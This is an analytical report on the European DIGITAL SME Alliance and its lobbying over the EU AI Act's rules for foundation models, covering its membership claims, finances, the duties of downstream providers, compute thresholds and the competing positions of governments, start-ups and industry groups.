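# The European DIGITAL SME Alliance and the AI Act's rules for foundation models

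## The association, its members and the law it set out to change

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance (DIGITAL SME) is a federation of national and regional associations of small technology firms, based in Brussels. It says it reaches more than 45,000 companies in the EU and neighbouring countries. These are small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which the EU defines as having fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. DIGITAL SME lobbies the EU institutions on their behalf, helps write technical standards and runs EU-funded projects.

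In 2021 the European DIGITAL SME Alliance took up the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. According to its own summary, it wanted lower compliance costs for companies and, unusually for a business lobby, strict regulation of foundation models. These are large AI models, trained on broad data, that other firms adapt into many products.

### From software patents to DIGITAL SME

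The federation grew out of a dispute over patents. In 2002 the European Commission proposed a directive on the patentability of inventions that run on computers. Many small developers feared it would let large companies with big patent portfolios sue them over ordinary code.

Part of the quarrel was about who could speak for small firms. In the press release *EICTA sends Microsoft to represent SMEs on software patents in EP*, FFII, a group that campaigned against software patents, accused EICTA, a technology trade body, of "dressing up Microsoft as an SME". It contrasted EICTA with "real SME associations", among them UEAPME, the European confederation of craft and small-business employers. FFII was a party to the dispute, so its view of EICTA's motives deserves less weight. The European Parliament rejected the directive in July 2005. Patent offices still went on granting software patents,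 according to the *Petition to stop software patents in Europe*.

UEAPME then set up a separate body for small computer firms, the Pan European ICT & eBusiness Network for SMEs, or PIN-SME. TechTaxi's *Small computer firms sing same song for Europe* (2007) listed the network's first subjects as software patents, technical standards, electronic invoicing, e-health and digital skills. A launch statement in Comms Business' *New Technology Association Gives UK Technology SMEs an EU Voice* traced the initiative to "past battles fought by small businesses on software patents". According to the statement, such patents entrenched monopolies and made it harder for different firms' software to work together. The federation's position on AI models raised a similar concern about small firms depending on technology controlled by a few large ones.

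Most accounts date the association's founding to 2007, the year of its launch, but the company-register data in Signumi's *European DIGITAL SME Alliance* give 13 August 2008. The network most likely started work in 2007 and was legally established as an international non-profit association under Belgian law the following summer. It launched its present name, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, in 2016 at CeBIT, the computer fair in Hanover.

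The alliance's president, Oliver Grün, founded and runs a German software company, GRÜN Software Group, and also heads BITMi, the German association of small and medium-sized IT firms. He was a vice-president of PIN-SME, as BITMi announced in *Oliver Grün neuer Vizepräsident im Europa-IT-Mittelstandsverband*, before members first elected him president of the alliance in 2015. His fourth term began at the general assembly of 11 December 2024. The alliance reported in *Elected Representatives to Drive Europe’s Digital Future* (2024) that the term lasts two years, so it ends in December 2026. The alliance also lists him as president on its undated *Administrative Council* page.

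Sebastiano Toffaletti, the secretary general, leads the staff. He already held the post when the European DIGITAL SME Alliance announced Grün's second election, and SOMO, a Dutch research group that investigates multinational companies, also quotes him as secretary general. The 2026 register data in Signumi list Grün and Toffaletti as administrators, which places Toffaletti on the governing body but does not confirm his job title.

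### Counting 45,000 firms

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Associations membership* opens membership to SME associations, regional clusters and innovation hubs. DIGITAL SME counts its members by adding up the firms that belong to these organisations. An individual company that wants a direct link can join a separate service, the European Digital Innovators Club.

The reported number of enterprises the association represents has varied widely. At the launch in 2007, TechTaxi reported that federations from eight countries represented more than 50,000 enterprises. After the federation changed its name, Trust-IT Services put the number at about 20,000, and DIGITAL SME gave "over 20.000" in 19 countries when it announced Grün's second mandate. *Elected representatives lead the path towards digital sovereignty* (European DIGITAL SME Alliance, 2021) gave a figure above 45,000 in October 2021,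 and the figure was the same in December 2024.

Some of this movement must come from associations joining or leaving; UKITA, the British founding member, is no longer listed as a member. But *European DIGITAL SME Alliance*, a page on the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, combines the current figure of 30 associations with the old figure of 20,000 firms. The total also stayed at 45,000 for three years while firms opened, closed and changed associations, so it is a rounded estimate at best.

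The number of associations is hard to reproduce too. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Members and Partners* names six full members:

- BITMi in Germany
- BASSCOM, the Bulgarian association of software companies
- Cluj IT, a network of Romanian IT companies
- CNA, an Italian confederation of craft and small businesses
- CONETIC, a Spanish confederation of IT and electronics companies
- Skillnet Ireland, a national agency for workforce training

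The list also includes 15 associate members, bringing the number of organisations with a direct tie to 21. Three of the associates are umbrella groups, and counting each of their members once brings the total to 35. The federation's usual figure of 30 (29 in the 2024 announcement) falls between these two totals.

Adding up the firms represented by each entry on the list could give a misleading total. Cluj IT is a full member and also belongs to the Balkan, Black Sea and Baltic ICT Clusters Network, an associate. Assintel, an Italian association of IT companies, is an associate and also belongs to another associate, the Italian Digital SME Alliance. Their firms are counted twice unless the duplicates are removed. Other entries only loosely fit the description of a digital SME group. The Italian alliance includes a national association of lift builders and lift maintenance firms, and Skillnet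 Ireland is a public training body, not a trade association. CNA covers crafts and small firms in general, so the total depends heavily on how many of its members are classed as digital.

The figure is still fair evidence of breadth, because the federation has contacts in most parts of Europe and can reach small software firms that would never open an office in Brussels. It is much weaker evidence of a mandate for a particular policy. A firm in Milan may have joined its local association for training or tax advice without ever having heard of foundation models, and that association belongs to a national alliance, which belongs to DIGITAL SME.

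Far fewer organisations hold formal power. Each full member sends one representative to the Administrative Council, which decides on new members. The board elected in 2024 consists of Grün and six vice-presidents. All seven come from the six full members and DIGITAL SME France, which the federation lists as an associate. The federation drew its comments on the Commission's proposal for the AI Act from a focus group of SME experts, and says it also did its own research and consulted SMEs. Trade associations normally work this way, and elected national leaders give the federation's positions an indirect mandate. A ballot of member firms, or a survey with published response numbers, would be better evidence that 45,000 companies wanted what DIGITAL SME asked for.

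### Money and allies

DIGITAL SME is small compared with the companies it wanted the EU to regulate, but it grew quickly during the negotiations. Its accounts, as reproduced by Signumi, show a gross margin (roughly, income minus the goods and services it bought) of €778,516 in 2022, €1,206,651 in 2023 and €1,394,274 in 2024. Its staff grew from 12.4 to 20.1 full-time equivalents over the same years. It had a surplus of €121,074 in 2022 and a loss of €83,182 in 2024.

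Those totals do not separate membership fees from project grants, or lobbying from other work, but the federation lists EU-funded projects first among its activities. Its EU-funded AI projects include the Generative AI Skills Academy, which plans more than 100 open teaching resources. DIGITAL SME also promotes EUSAiR, an initiative to shape the EU's regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised environments where firms test AI systems with help from a public authority. At the end of 2024, the federation held €2.8 million in cash and owed €2.3 million. An organisation that receives grants in advance might well show such a balance, but the headline figures do not identify the creditors.

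SOMO describes DIGITAL SME as a trade association that takes no money from Big Tech. This matters because the group argued for heavier duties on the largest model developers, and the most obvious suspicion would be that one technology giant was paying for a campaign against another. SOMO's description does not establish how far the federation depends on the Commission, which proposes EU digital law and manages many of the EU's grants. The federation also has commercial allies through the Coalition for App Fairness, which campaigns against Apple's and Google's control of their app stores and whose founders include two larger companies, Spotify and Epic Games. Its older ties are to SMEunited, formerly UEAPME, and to Small Business Standards, a body it helped to found that represents SMEs in standard-setting.

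### How the AI Act works

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, attaches duties to the uses of AI according to their risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* sets out four levels:

- **Unacceptable risk.** The Act bans nine practices, among them social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet. Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025. The ninth, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, dates from a 2026 amendment and applies from December of that year.
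- **High risk.** These systems can seriously affect health, safety or fundamental rights. Examples are software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates people for credit, and AI safety components in robot-assisted surgery. They carry the heaviest product duties.
- **Limited risk.** Duties here mostly concern openness: a chatbot's users must learn that they are dealing with a machine.
- **Minimal or no risk.** Most AI systems fall here, and the Act adds no specific product duties.

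A firm's duties depend on its role. Article 3 defines providers and deployers without regard to size. A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer is an organisation or person that uses a system under its own authority, other than for private purposes.

A ten-person company might buy access to a large language model, build a tool on it that ranks job applicants, and sell the tool to employers. The employers are deployers, who must follow the instructions, monitor how the system performs and assign someone competent to oversee it. The ten-person company is the provider of a high-risk system, even though it trained no model. It has to manage its risks and data, document the system and make human oversight possible. Only the model's developer knows some of what the company needs for this,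 such as how the model was trained and where it fails. The final Act also regulates that developer, as the provider of a general-purpose AI model, which negotiators in 2023 usually called a foundation model. These rules are separate from the Act's four levels of risk. DIGITAL SME fought hardest over how to divide duties between the developer and the company building on its model.

Before the provider can sell a high-risk system, it must also complete a conformity assessment, which shows whether the system meets the Act's requirements. For most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment, the provider checks its own design, documents and quality management. Some biometric systems must be assessed by an outside body unless the provider has fully followed the relevant European standards. Where AI is part of a product that already has its own safety law, such as a medical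 device, the assessment follows that law and often involves an outside body. The difference matters to a small firm because an outside assessment brings fees and a wait that the firm cannot control. DIGITAL SME offers an online "AI Act Conformity Tool", developed with Small Business Standards and the innovation network EIT Digital. The tool is a questionnaire that sorts a system into one of the four risk levels and suggests next steps, but it does not replace the legal assessment.

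### From proposal to law

The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021, nineteen months before the release of ChatGPT. It had designed the proposal for systems with a definite purpose and included no separate rules for models that could serve thousands of purposes. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position in December 2022 and added provisions on general-purpose AI. The European Parliament went further by putting duties directly on the providers of foundation models in its position, which it adopted on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions.

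Parliament and the Council then negotiated a single text in trilogues, closed meetings in which the Commission also takes part, and reached a political deal late on 8 December 2023. Foundation models were among the last points to be settled, so between June and December a lobby group could still hope to change how the Act divided duties between model developers and the firms that build on their models. Parliament approved the final text in March 2024 and the Council in May. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with most of its duties due to apply in stages over the following years.

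## Which firms should carry the duties for a foundation model

Before DIGITAL SME asked for rules on large models, it worried about small firms that share and combine open components. It raised this concern in *European AI Act*, a 2021 summary of its position paper on the Commission's proposal. Many SMEs build on freely available tools, algorithms and data, and keep revising what they build. The association asked whether someone who puts an algorithm online for everyone would count as the developer of an AI system, and so be responsible for it. It raised a similar question about products still at the proof-of-concept stage. In the first example, the small firm is a supplier, and the association wanted to keep it from being held responsible for what others build with its algorithm.

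By the autumn of 2022 DIGITAL SME was mostly defending small firms as customers. Sixty companies and business associations signed its *AI Act Open Letter Supporting AI Innovators*, which went to members of the European Parliament with seven demands: guidance for SMEs, mandatory sandboxes, a place for SMEs in standard-setting, fines scaled to the size of the firm, an AI Board that would also support innovation, balanced obligations, and investment in European digital infrastructure. The demand for balanced obligations is the one that concerns foundation models. The association explained in *Future Technologies & Artificial Intelligence* that some changes to the draft were pushing responsibility "from the large technology developers to the smaller providers and users".

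DIGITAL SME set out its reasons in *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators*, a statement from the same year. Small firms cannot afford to train the most advanced models, so they rent access through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another. A handful of companies, none of them European, offer such models. If the law puts the duties on the firms that rent, compliance will be too expensive for them at best, and at worst impossible because they lack the necessary information. A developer could make its model comply once, before sale, for what might be hundreds of customers. The association concluded that developers should carry "a fair share of the burden".

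### A CV-screening tool, duty by duty

The association said that a firm renting a model could not satisfy Articles 9, 10, 11, 15 and 17. For example, the Act treats a ten-person company with a CV-ranking tool built on a rented model as the provider of a high-risk system. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the amended Act, gives the duties in their current form.

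- Article 9 requires a risk management system that covers the tool's whole life. The company can foresee that employers will trust the ranking too much, or that the tool will mark down people with career breaks, and it can test for both. It has no means of checking how the developer managed risks while training the model.
- Article 10 covers data. Training, validation and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and the provider must examine them for bias. The company has never seen the model's training data. A narrower rule, limited to test data, applies to systems whose development involves no training of models, but it is open to argument whether a product built on someone else's trained model qualifies.
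- Article 11 requires technical documentation. The company can describe its own instructions to the model, its scoring rules and its tests. The Act's list of contents anticipates pre-trained tools from third parties and asks how the provider used or modified them. For anything about the model's design and training, the company depends on the developer.
- Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The company can measure accuracy on a set of real CVs, and can submit the same CV under different names to see whether the ranking moves. It cannot repair the model. If the developer changes the model behind the API, the old measurements may no longer hold.
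- Article 17 requires a quality management system, meaning written procedures for design, testing, data and incidents. This is heavy work for ten people, though the Act lets a provider scale it to its size. The company has no say over the developer's own procedures.

"Impossible" is therefore too strong a word for Articles 9 and 17, which mainly concern how the company runs its own product. It is more accurate for Article 10 and parts of Articles 11 and 15. The company mostly lacks information and warning of changes, and a document or a contract could supply both. The example makes a good case for requiring developers to inform their customers, but a weaker one for having an outside body inspect the model, because that also depends on the premise that customers cannot rely on what developers tell them. The association did make this point, warning that SMEs would be "entirely dependent on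 the good faith" of the developers.

The Alliance made its argument less clear by writing of "users", "downstream users" and "deployers" as if they were one group. Teichmann's *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) separates foundation model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. The CV company is an integrator and its customers are deployers, whose duties are much lighter. The argument about missing information is strongest for integrators of high-risk systems, a smaller group than all the SMEs that use AI.

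### The proposal of December 2023

Days before what negotiators hoped would be the last trilogue, DIGITAL SME turned the principle into a proposal. Germany, France and Italy had just suggested letting the developers of foundation models regulate themselves. In *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation*, DIGITAL SME welcomed self-regulation for start-ups and medium-sized companies but rejected it for large, dominant developers. It proposed that providers of very large models should have to pass a third-party conformity assessment.

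DIGITAL SME borrowed from the Digital Markets Act, the EU's 2022 law on dominant online platforms, to define "very large". That law presumes that a platform service is an important gateway between businesses and consumers if it has at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. For models, DIGITAL SME suggested thresholds for computing power, number of end users and number of business users, but gave no figures. It called the three thresholds "complementary", which leaves open whether a model would have to cross all of them or only one. The two readings produce very different lists of regulated companies.

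Negotiators were already considering user counts two months earlier, when Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) urged them to reject a planned tier for "general purpose systems at scale". Google also warned that the proposed thresholds might be poor proxies for risk in such a young field. Its opposition is unsurprising, since it stood to carry the duties, but the warning has some force because a user count measures how widely a model has spread, not what it can do.

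Along with its thresholds, the association asked for a precise definition of high-risk applications. It cited unnamed researchers as saying that up to 58% of AI systems could be high-risk under the original definition, and that many innovative SMEs would be forced out of the market. The figure matches Liebl and Klein's *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), a study that the Munich initiative appliedAI published with Bavaria's digital ministry.

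Liebl and Klein took 106 examples of AI in ordinary company functions, such as marketing, purchasing and human resources, from a public library of use cases and classified each against the drafts of the Act. Nineteen examples (18%) were high-risk, 44 were low-risk, one might be prohibited and 42 (40%) were unclear. The 58% figure adds the high-risk and unclear cases together. Liebl and Klein expected cautious companies to treat doubtful systems as high-risk, but their discussions with the EU institutions suggested that most of the doubtful cases could be low-risk. Their sample left out medicine, education and public administration, and some descriptions were too thin to classify. The study measured how hard the drafts were to apply to a set of office uses and did not estimate the share of high-risk systems on the European market. The 18% of cases that were clearly high-risk is only a little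 above the 5–15% that the Commission had predicted.

*Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a later study from a sister organisation, the appliedAI Institute for Europe, gives a better idea of the burden on small firms. It classified the riskiest use case of each of 628 German AI start-ups. It could not settle 69 cases, and 142 of the other 559 (25.4%) were high-risk. Adding the unsettled cases to the high-risk ones, as the 58% figure does, gives about 34% of all 628. That is still a lot of start-ups, and more than the Commission's early estimate would suggest, although counting only each firm's riskiest use case pushes the share up.

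The final Act also exempts some listed uses that pose no significant risk. appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* notes that the 2023 classification did not consider this exemption. The exemption does not help the CV company. Nine of the ten human-resources systems in the 2023 sample were clearly high-risk, and systems that profile people are not exempt. In July 2026, other firms were still unsure whether their systems were high-risk, as the Commission was consulting on its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*.

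### Dominance, ability to comply and danger

DIGITAL SME gave three reasons for regulating a model, and they do not all apply to the same models. Grün, its president, said in the December proposal that models should be regulated only "if they dominate the market". The 2022 statement pointed to the developer's ability to comply, since it has the data, the documents and the money. The third reason was danger, and Silicon Republic's *European SMEs raise issue with potential AI Act changes* (2023) quotes the association as wanting compliance "at the source, where most risks for fundamental rights and safety stem from".

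A lab of twenty people might have few customers but a model that is very good at finding security holes in software. It isn't dominant, so under Grün's test it should be exempt. It knows its model well enough to document it, though it might struggle to pay for an outside assessment. If danger is the reason for regulating, the lab's size is irrelevant, because one attacker with access to the model could do serious harm. The December proposal would have covered this lab only if the computing threshold applied on its own and the lab had used enough computing power to meet it.

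A mediocre model built into thousands of business products with tens of millions of users is dominant enough to fall under the rules, and its developer can presumably pay to comply. Nobody will use the model to break into a power grid, but if it misjudges foreign qualifications, it will do so in every recruitment tool built on it. Because wide use makes even a modest fault more harmful, there is reason to test the model for bias and reliability, but little reason to apply the same checks as for the security model.

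Market dominance is a better reason for imposing duties under competition law than under product safety law. Customers of a dominant supplier need fair terms and protection against sudden changes, whether or not the model is dangerous. In a later paper, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance also turned to competition rules, urging the EU to designate AI "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act. A developer's ability to comply is a reason to require it to inform its customers, and that duty should apply to small developers as well. If Parliament and the Council had adopted the December proposal in full, a CV company that chose a small European model over an American one might not have received the documents that the association had called indispensable in 2022.

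Opponents of rules for foundation models argued that risk depends on how a model is used. The same model can draft a birthday card or rank job applicants, and only the ranking threatens anyone's livelihood. Technology associations made this argument in DOT Europe's *Why Proposed Regulations Miss the Mark on Tech Neutrality and Risk-Based Control* (2023), a joint statement criticising the plans for general-purpose AI.

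The association replied that compliance belongs at the source, which is right for some faults and wrong for others. If a model learned from its training data to rate women's CVs lower, the developer is best placed to find and correct the fault, and one correction helps every customer. If the CV company tells the model to prefer applicants without gaps in their employment, the fault arises downstream and no inspection of the model would reveal it. An assessor who approved the model also could not vouch for its accuracy at ranking nurses for a hospital in Lisbon. Grün accepted much of this objection when he said that "we should only regulate applications on a risk basis", with dominant models as the exception. But if most risks stem from the source, they stem from small developers' models too. The association never reconciled the two positions in these statements.

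### What the final Act provides

After the deal of 8 December, DIGITAL SME said in *The EU agrees on rules to support the uptake of trustworthy AI* that the agreement reflected many of its requests. It highlighted the strict regulation of models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). It said this threshold "likely includes only three US-based companies right now" and would give legal certainty to firms that build on those models.

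The threshold remains in the European Commission's *Article 51*, the official consolidated text of July 2026. A general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, and the Act presumes that it has them once training passes 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. DIGITAL SME told its members that the criteria "exclude SMEs", but the article contains no exemption for small companies. Hardly any small company could have paid for that much computing in 2023, but prices can change. The twenty-person lab with the dangerous model could fall under these rules, on grounds that Grün had rejected.

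Annex XIII of the Act, which lists what the Commission must consider when it designates a model, includes user numbers but gives them less force than the association wanted. According to the annex as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the internal market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Digital Markets Act uses the same number. The annex also mentions registered end users, but gives no figure. Neither count is enough to classify a model automatically, so a mediocre but popular model escapes the extra duties unless the Commission decides that its impact warrants them.

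The AI Act does not require the third-party assessment that the association wanted. Under Article 55, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, the provider of a systemic-risk model must evaluate its own model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. No outside body has to approve the model before it goes on sale, but since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, request access to a model for its own evaluation, order a recall and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

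For the CV company, the 10^25 threshold matters less than the duty to share documentation, which also applies to models below it. The European Commission's *Article 53* obliges providers of general-purpose models to give firms that build on them enough documentation to understand a model's capabilities and limits and to meet their own obligations. This answers much of the complaint of 2022, though trade secrets limit what the developer must disclose. Models released under a free and open-source licence with public weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are exempt unless they pose systemic risk. The exemption protects small firms that publish open models, as the association had wanted in 2021. A company that builds on an exempt model can download and test it, but Article 53 gives it no right to the documentation.

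The European Commission's *Article 25* also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model used in it to have a written contract specifying what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. This requirement, amended in 2026, covers general-purpose models, even those released under an open licence, though it is hard to see how a developer would sign an agreement with everyone who downloads its model. The CV company can insist on an agreement, but the article gives it no extra bargaining power over the price or the details.

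DIGITAL SME expected more help from model contract clauses, which it said small firms could use to offset the economic dominance of larger ones. Under Article 25, the AI Office, the Commission's AI department, can recommend such clauses but doesn't have to, and companies are free to ignore them.

A company that builds on a finished system, such as a chatbot, is in a weaker position. If it turns the chatbot into a recruitment tool, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider must then supply documentation, disclose known failure modes and allow access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use might be enough, so a small firm should read those terms before building.

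If a model provider withholds what Article 53 requires, a firm that builds on the model can now complain to the European Commission through its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), which opened at the end of July. The Commission treats complaints as confidential but does not accept anonymous ones, and a ten-person company may hesitate to report the supplier its only product depends on.

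The European Commission also settled part of the liability question from 2021. The Commission's *General FAQ* on its 2025 guidelines says that a firm that fine-tunes a model, adapting it with its own data, becomes a model provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the firm neither knows nor can estimate that amount, the threshold for a systemic-risk model is a third of 10^25 operations, according to the law firm Freshfields. Fine-tuning a model to read CVs would take a tiny fraction of that. The company would still have all the duties of a provider for its high-risk recruitment tool, but would not take on those for the model.

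The association's estimate of three US companies was sound at the time. Epoch AI, a research group, keeps a list of models that it estimates passed 10^25 operations. The listed models that were public by the day of the deal came from OpenAI, Google and Inflection. By mid-2025 the list had 33 models from twelve developers: seven American, three Chinese, one Saudi and one French. Another 22 models were too close to the threshold to classify. The figures are approximate because many developers do not publish their training compute, and Epoch's estimates from test scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

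The French developer is Mistral, the kind of European challenger that the association did not want the rules to hold back. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large, released less than three months after the deal, took 1.1 × 10^25 operations to train, just over the threshold. No model from China's DeepSeek is among the 33, yet Epoch AI's *2025 impact report* (2026) describes DeepSeek R1 as closing the gap with American models released months earlier. The threshold has become a poor guide to market dominance and an imperfect guide to capability.

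The number of models above any fixed compute threshold will keep rising. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations, ten times the Act's threshold, by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. It concluded that regulators would have to supervise many more models or raise the threshold. Article 51 lets the Commission raise the Act's threshold, but the consolidated text of July 2026 still had the 2023 figure.

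## Who spoke for small firms in the lobbying of 2022 and 2023

Three weeks before the December 2023 deal, the governments of France, Germany and Italy asked for nearly the opposite of what DIGITAL SME wanted. They also talked about helping European challengers, but they meant companies that develop models, while DIGITAL SME mostly meant companies that pay to use them.

Italy, France and Germany proposed in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023) to regulate the applications of AI rather than the technology itself. Developers of foundation models would follow codes of conduct, an arrangement the governments called "mandatory self-regulation". They would have to produce a model card describing what a model can do, its limits, and the results of tests for bias and security. A governance body could check the cards and receive reports of breaches. There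 would be no fines at first. A system of sanctions could follow only if developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules without correcting the fault, and after an impact assessment.

A good model card would have given the ten-person company with the CV-ranking tool much of the information it lacked. If the card was poor, the company could have reported the developer, and the authority would have made the suspicion public, but nobody could have fined the developer in the early years.

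The governments also rejected a "two-tier approach", which would have put heavier duties on the most powerful models. Agence Europe, in *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, called the paper a U-turn and judged that a compromise with graduated duties was becoming less likely. Parliament wanted the rules in the Act itself. Its co-rapporteur Brando Benifei had said three days earlier that leaving them to later implementing acts was "not the desired scenario".

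### Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha

Mistral AI in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg were the two companies most closely associated with the governments' position. According to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that investigates and campaigns against corporate lobbying, Mistral started in April 2023 and had 22 employees. By headcount, it was itself an SME and smaller than many of the firms DIGITAL SME represents.

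Mistral was unusually well connected for its size. Just over two months after its founding, its representatives met Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission's digital department. Its co-founder Cédric O had been France's secretary of state for digital affairs, and had called for more regulation while in that post in 2022. In 2023 he helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that the AI Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness. President Macron invited Mistral and another start-up, Dust, to dinner at the Elysée. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that the top of the French state had made an announcement based on something he had said the week before.

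Corporate Europe Observatory and its German counterpart, LobbyControl, documented 12 meetings between Aleph Alpha and German ministers or state secretaries from June to November 2023. The company met Chancellor Olaf Scholz, economy minister Robert Habeck and digital minister Volker Wissing, among others. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, also attended the cabinet's retreat in August. The company's entry in the German lobby register, the German Bundestag's *Aleph Alpha GmbH* (2026), shows that it first registered on 17 August 2023, partway through these meetings.

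LobbyControl obtained papers in which Aleph Alpha argued that the law should cover applications and not models. The three governments made the same argument in November. Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that the two start-ups had "tipped the scales". The meetings prove that the start-ups had access, but the shared argument is weak evidence of influence because many others were making it. In September 2023, CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, led 15 associations in asking for rules on high-risk uses only. Polu's remark is better evidence, at least for France, though he had reason to overstate his own importance.

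The final Act has two tiers and fines for model providers, which the governments had not wanted, but Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the result "perfectly manageable for us".

In February 2024 Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and a €15 million investment in the company. Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft's lobbying. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported that the large American companies had lobbied less towards the end of the negotiations, when Mistral was making their case. That would also have happened without a secret arrangement, since Microsoft and Mistral both stood to gain from lighter rules.

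### A bill of €300,000

Five days after the governments' paper, DIGITALEUROPE, a large trade association whose members include Amazon, published *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023), a joint statement with 32 national industry associations. The signatories supported limiting the rules for foundation models to transparency. They argued that nobody could measure whether a model was "high-impact", and that companies should be able to divide responsibilities among themselves. They also claimed that an SME with 50 employees could face compliance costs of "well over €300,000" for placing a single AI product on the market.

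DIGITALEUROPE took the figure from page 153 of the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies carried out before the Commission published its proposal. The page gives a range of €216,000 to €319,000 for the first year, so "well over €300,000" overstates even the top of the range. The range also applies only to a firm that must build a quality management system from scratch. A firm of the same size that already has one would pay €159,000 to €202,000.

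CEPS had already corrected another group for misusing these numbers. Its *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) pointed out that the Act requires only providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. CEPS had assumed that about a tenth of AI systems would be high-risk. DIGITALEUROPE left out the words "high-risk", so a reader could easily think that any AI product would cost this much.

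The estimates are rough. They come from one expert at Philips, who described a company with 100 employees launching a medical device. Six of the eleven people who answered a workshop survey considered his numbers the most realistic. The researchers adjusted them for smaller firms by treating roughly half of the set-up and audit costs as fixed. They priced staff time at €32 an hour, which most workshop participants thought too low for AI experts, and did not estimate the cost of delays in reaching the market. They counted the work of meeting the requirements on data, accuracy and so on separately. DIGITALEUROPE could have used these points to argue for a higher total, but it cited the page with the lower one.

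Under the study's formula, the ten-person CV company's costs come to about €177,000 to €252,000. That includes €46,000 to €67,000 for outside audits and reviews, which the company could avoid because it may assess its own recruitment tool. The rest is still a lot for ten people, so DIGITALEUROPE was right that the Act could hurt small firms.

But lighter rules for foundation models would not have reduced this cost, because it comes from the duties on high-risk systems. Those duties fall on the firm that sells the product, whatever the law requires of the model's developer. DIGITAL SME cited the same burden to argue that developers should do more of the work, and its reasoning was better on this point. A later opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, puts the initial cost for a 50-person firm with a high-risk product at €320,000 to €600,000, with the lowest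 figure about the same as the study's highest.

DIGITALEUROPE's objection to the term "high-impact" was more reasonable, since training compute, the final Act's measure, is only a loose guide to impact. Four days later, DOT Europe and five other technology associations made the point more carefully, asking that any measure reflect the scientific consensus. They also wanted the Act to create a formal way for model providers to share information on capabilities and limitations with the companies using their models. DIGITAL SME had been asking for much the same information since 2022. The two sides disagreed more about whether an outside body should check what developers say. DIGITALEUROPE's idea of letting companies allocate responsibilities also suits large companies better than small ones, because a ten-person firm accepts Google's terms without negotiating.

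### Why a small firm might side with the model developers

Martin Ragan co-founded Cequence.io, a Slovak start-up whose chatbot searches companies' contracts and answers questions about them. The chatbot runs on a foundation model, so Cequence.io is the kind of downstream firm that DIGITAL SME wanted to protect. Yet Ragan leaned towards the three governments' position when Bathke asked him about the dispute for *What does the EU's AI Act mean for Europe's SMEs?* (2023), an article for the German broadcaster DW. He feared that while a European company waited for regulators to approve a new model, an American company could copy the idea and reach the market first. "This means you could lose your entire business," he said. But he also thought regulation could make clients more willing to trust his company with sensitive data.

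The argument for his position is strong. Testing, documentation and legal advice cost a developer with 22 employees almost as much as one with thousands, so strict rules favour the companies that already lead. If the European challengers give up, firms like Cequence.io will have fewer suppliers and less bargaining power, and will depend even more on the handful of foreign companies that DIGITAL SME complained about in 2022. A badly designed rule could do this damage before anyone could correct it, whereas a code of conduct is easier to revise. Start-up associations, similarly worried about rushed legislation, asked lawmakers in Adigital's *European startup and AI associations call for an AI Act* not to write new provisions for every AI application that attracts public attention, and gave ChatGPT as the example.

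DIGITAL SME's proposed exemption for smaller developers addresses fixed costs, but not what happens when those developers grow. Investors in a European challenger want it to become large, and they would know that it would then face the heavier duties. This makes the governments' opposition to two tiers easier to understand, since Mistral soon outgrew the lower tier, by Epoch AI's estimate.

Even so, the argument is a better case for cheap, workable duties on developers than for no enforceable duties. Ragan was worried about waiting for approval, which a duty to hand over documents does not require. His competitors would also benefit from reliable information about the models they rent. Some small businesses were more concerned about liability, which a code of conduct for model developers would not have settled. Margarete Rudzki of ZDH, the German confederation of crafts and small businesses,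 told Bathke that the main question was who would be liable if, say, an AI-powered garage door hurt a neighbour's child.

### The complaint about shell organisations

More than a year earlier, DIGITAL SME had questioned its opponents' right to speak for small firms. In its 2022 statement on general-purpose AI, it warned MEPs that Big Tech was using "shell organisations" to pose as representatives of start-ups and SMEs. Its evidence was a letter that three social-democratic MEPs, Paul Tang, Christel Schaldemose and René Repasi, had sent to the Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, that July.

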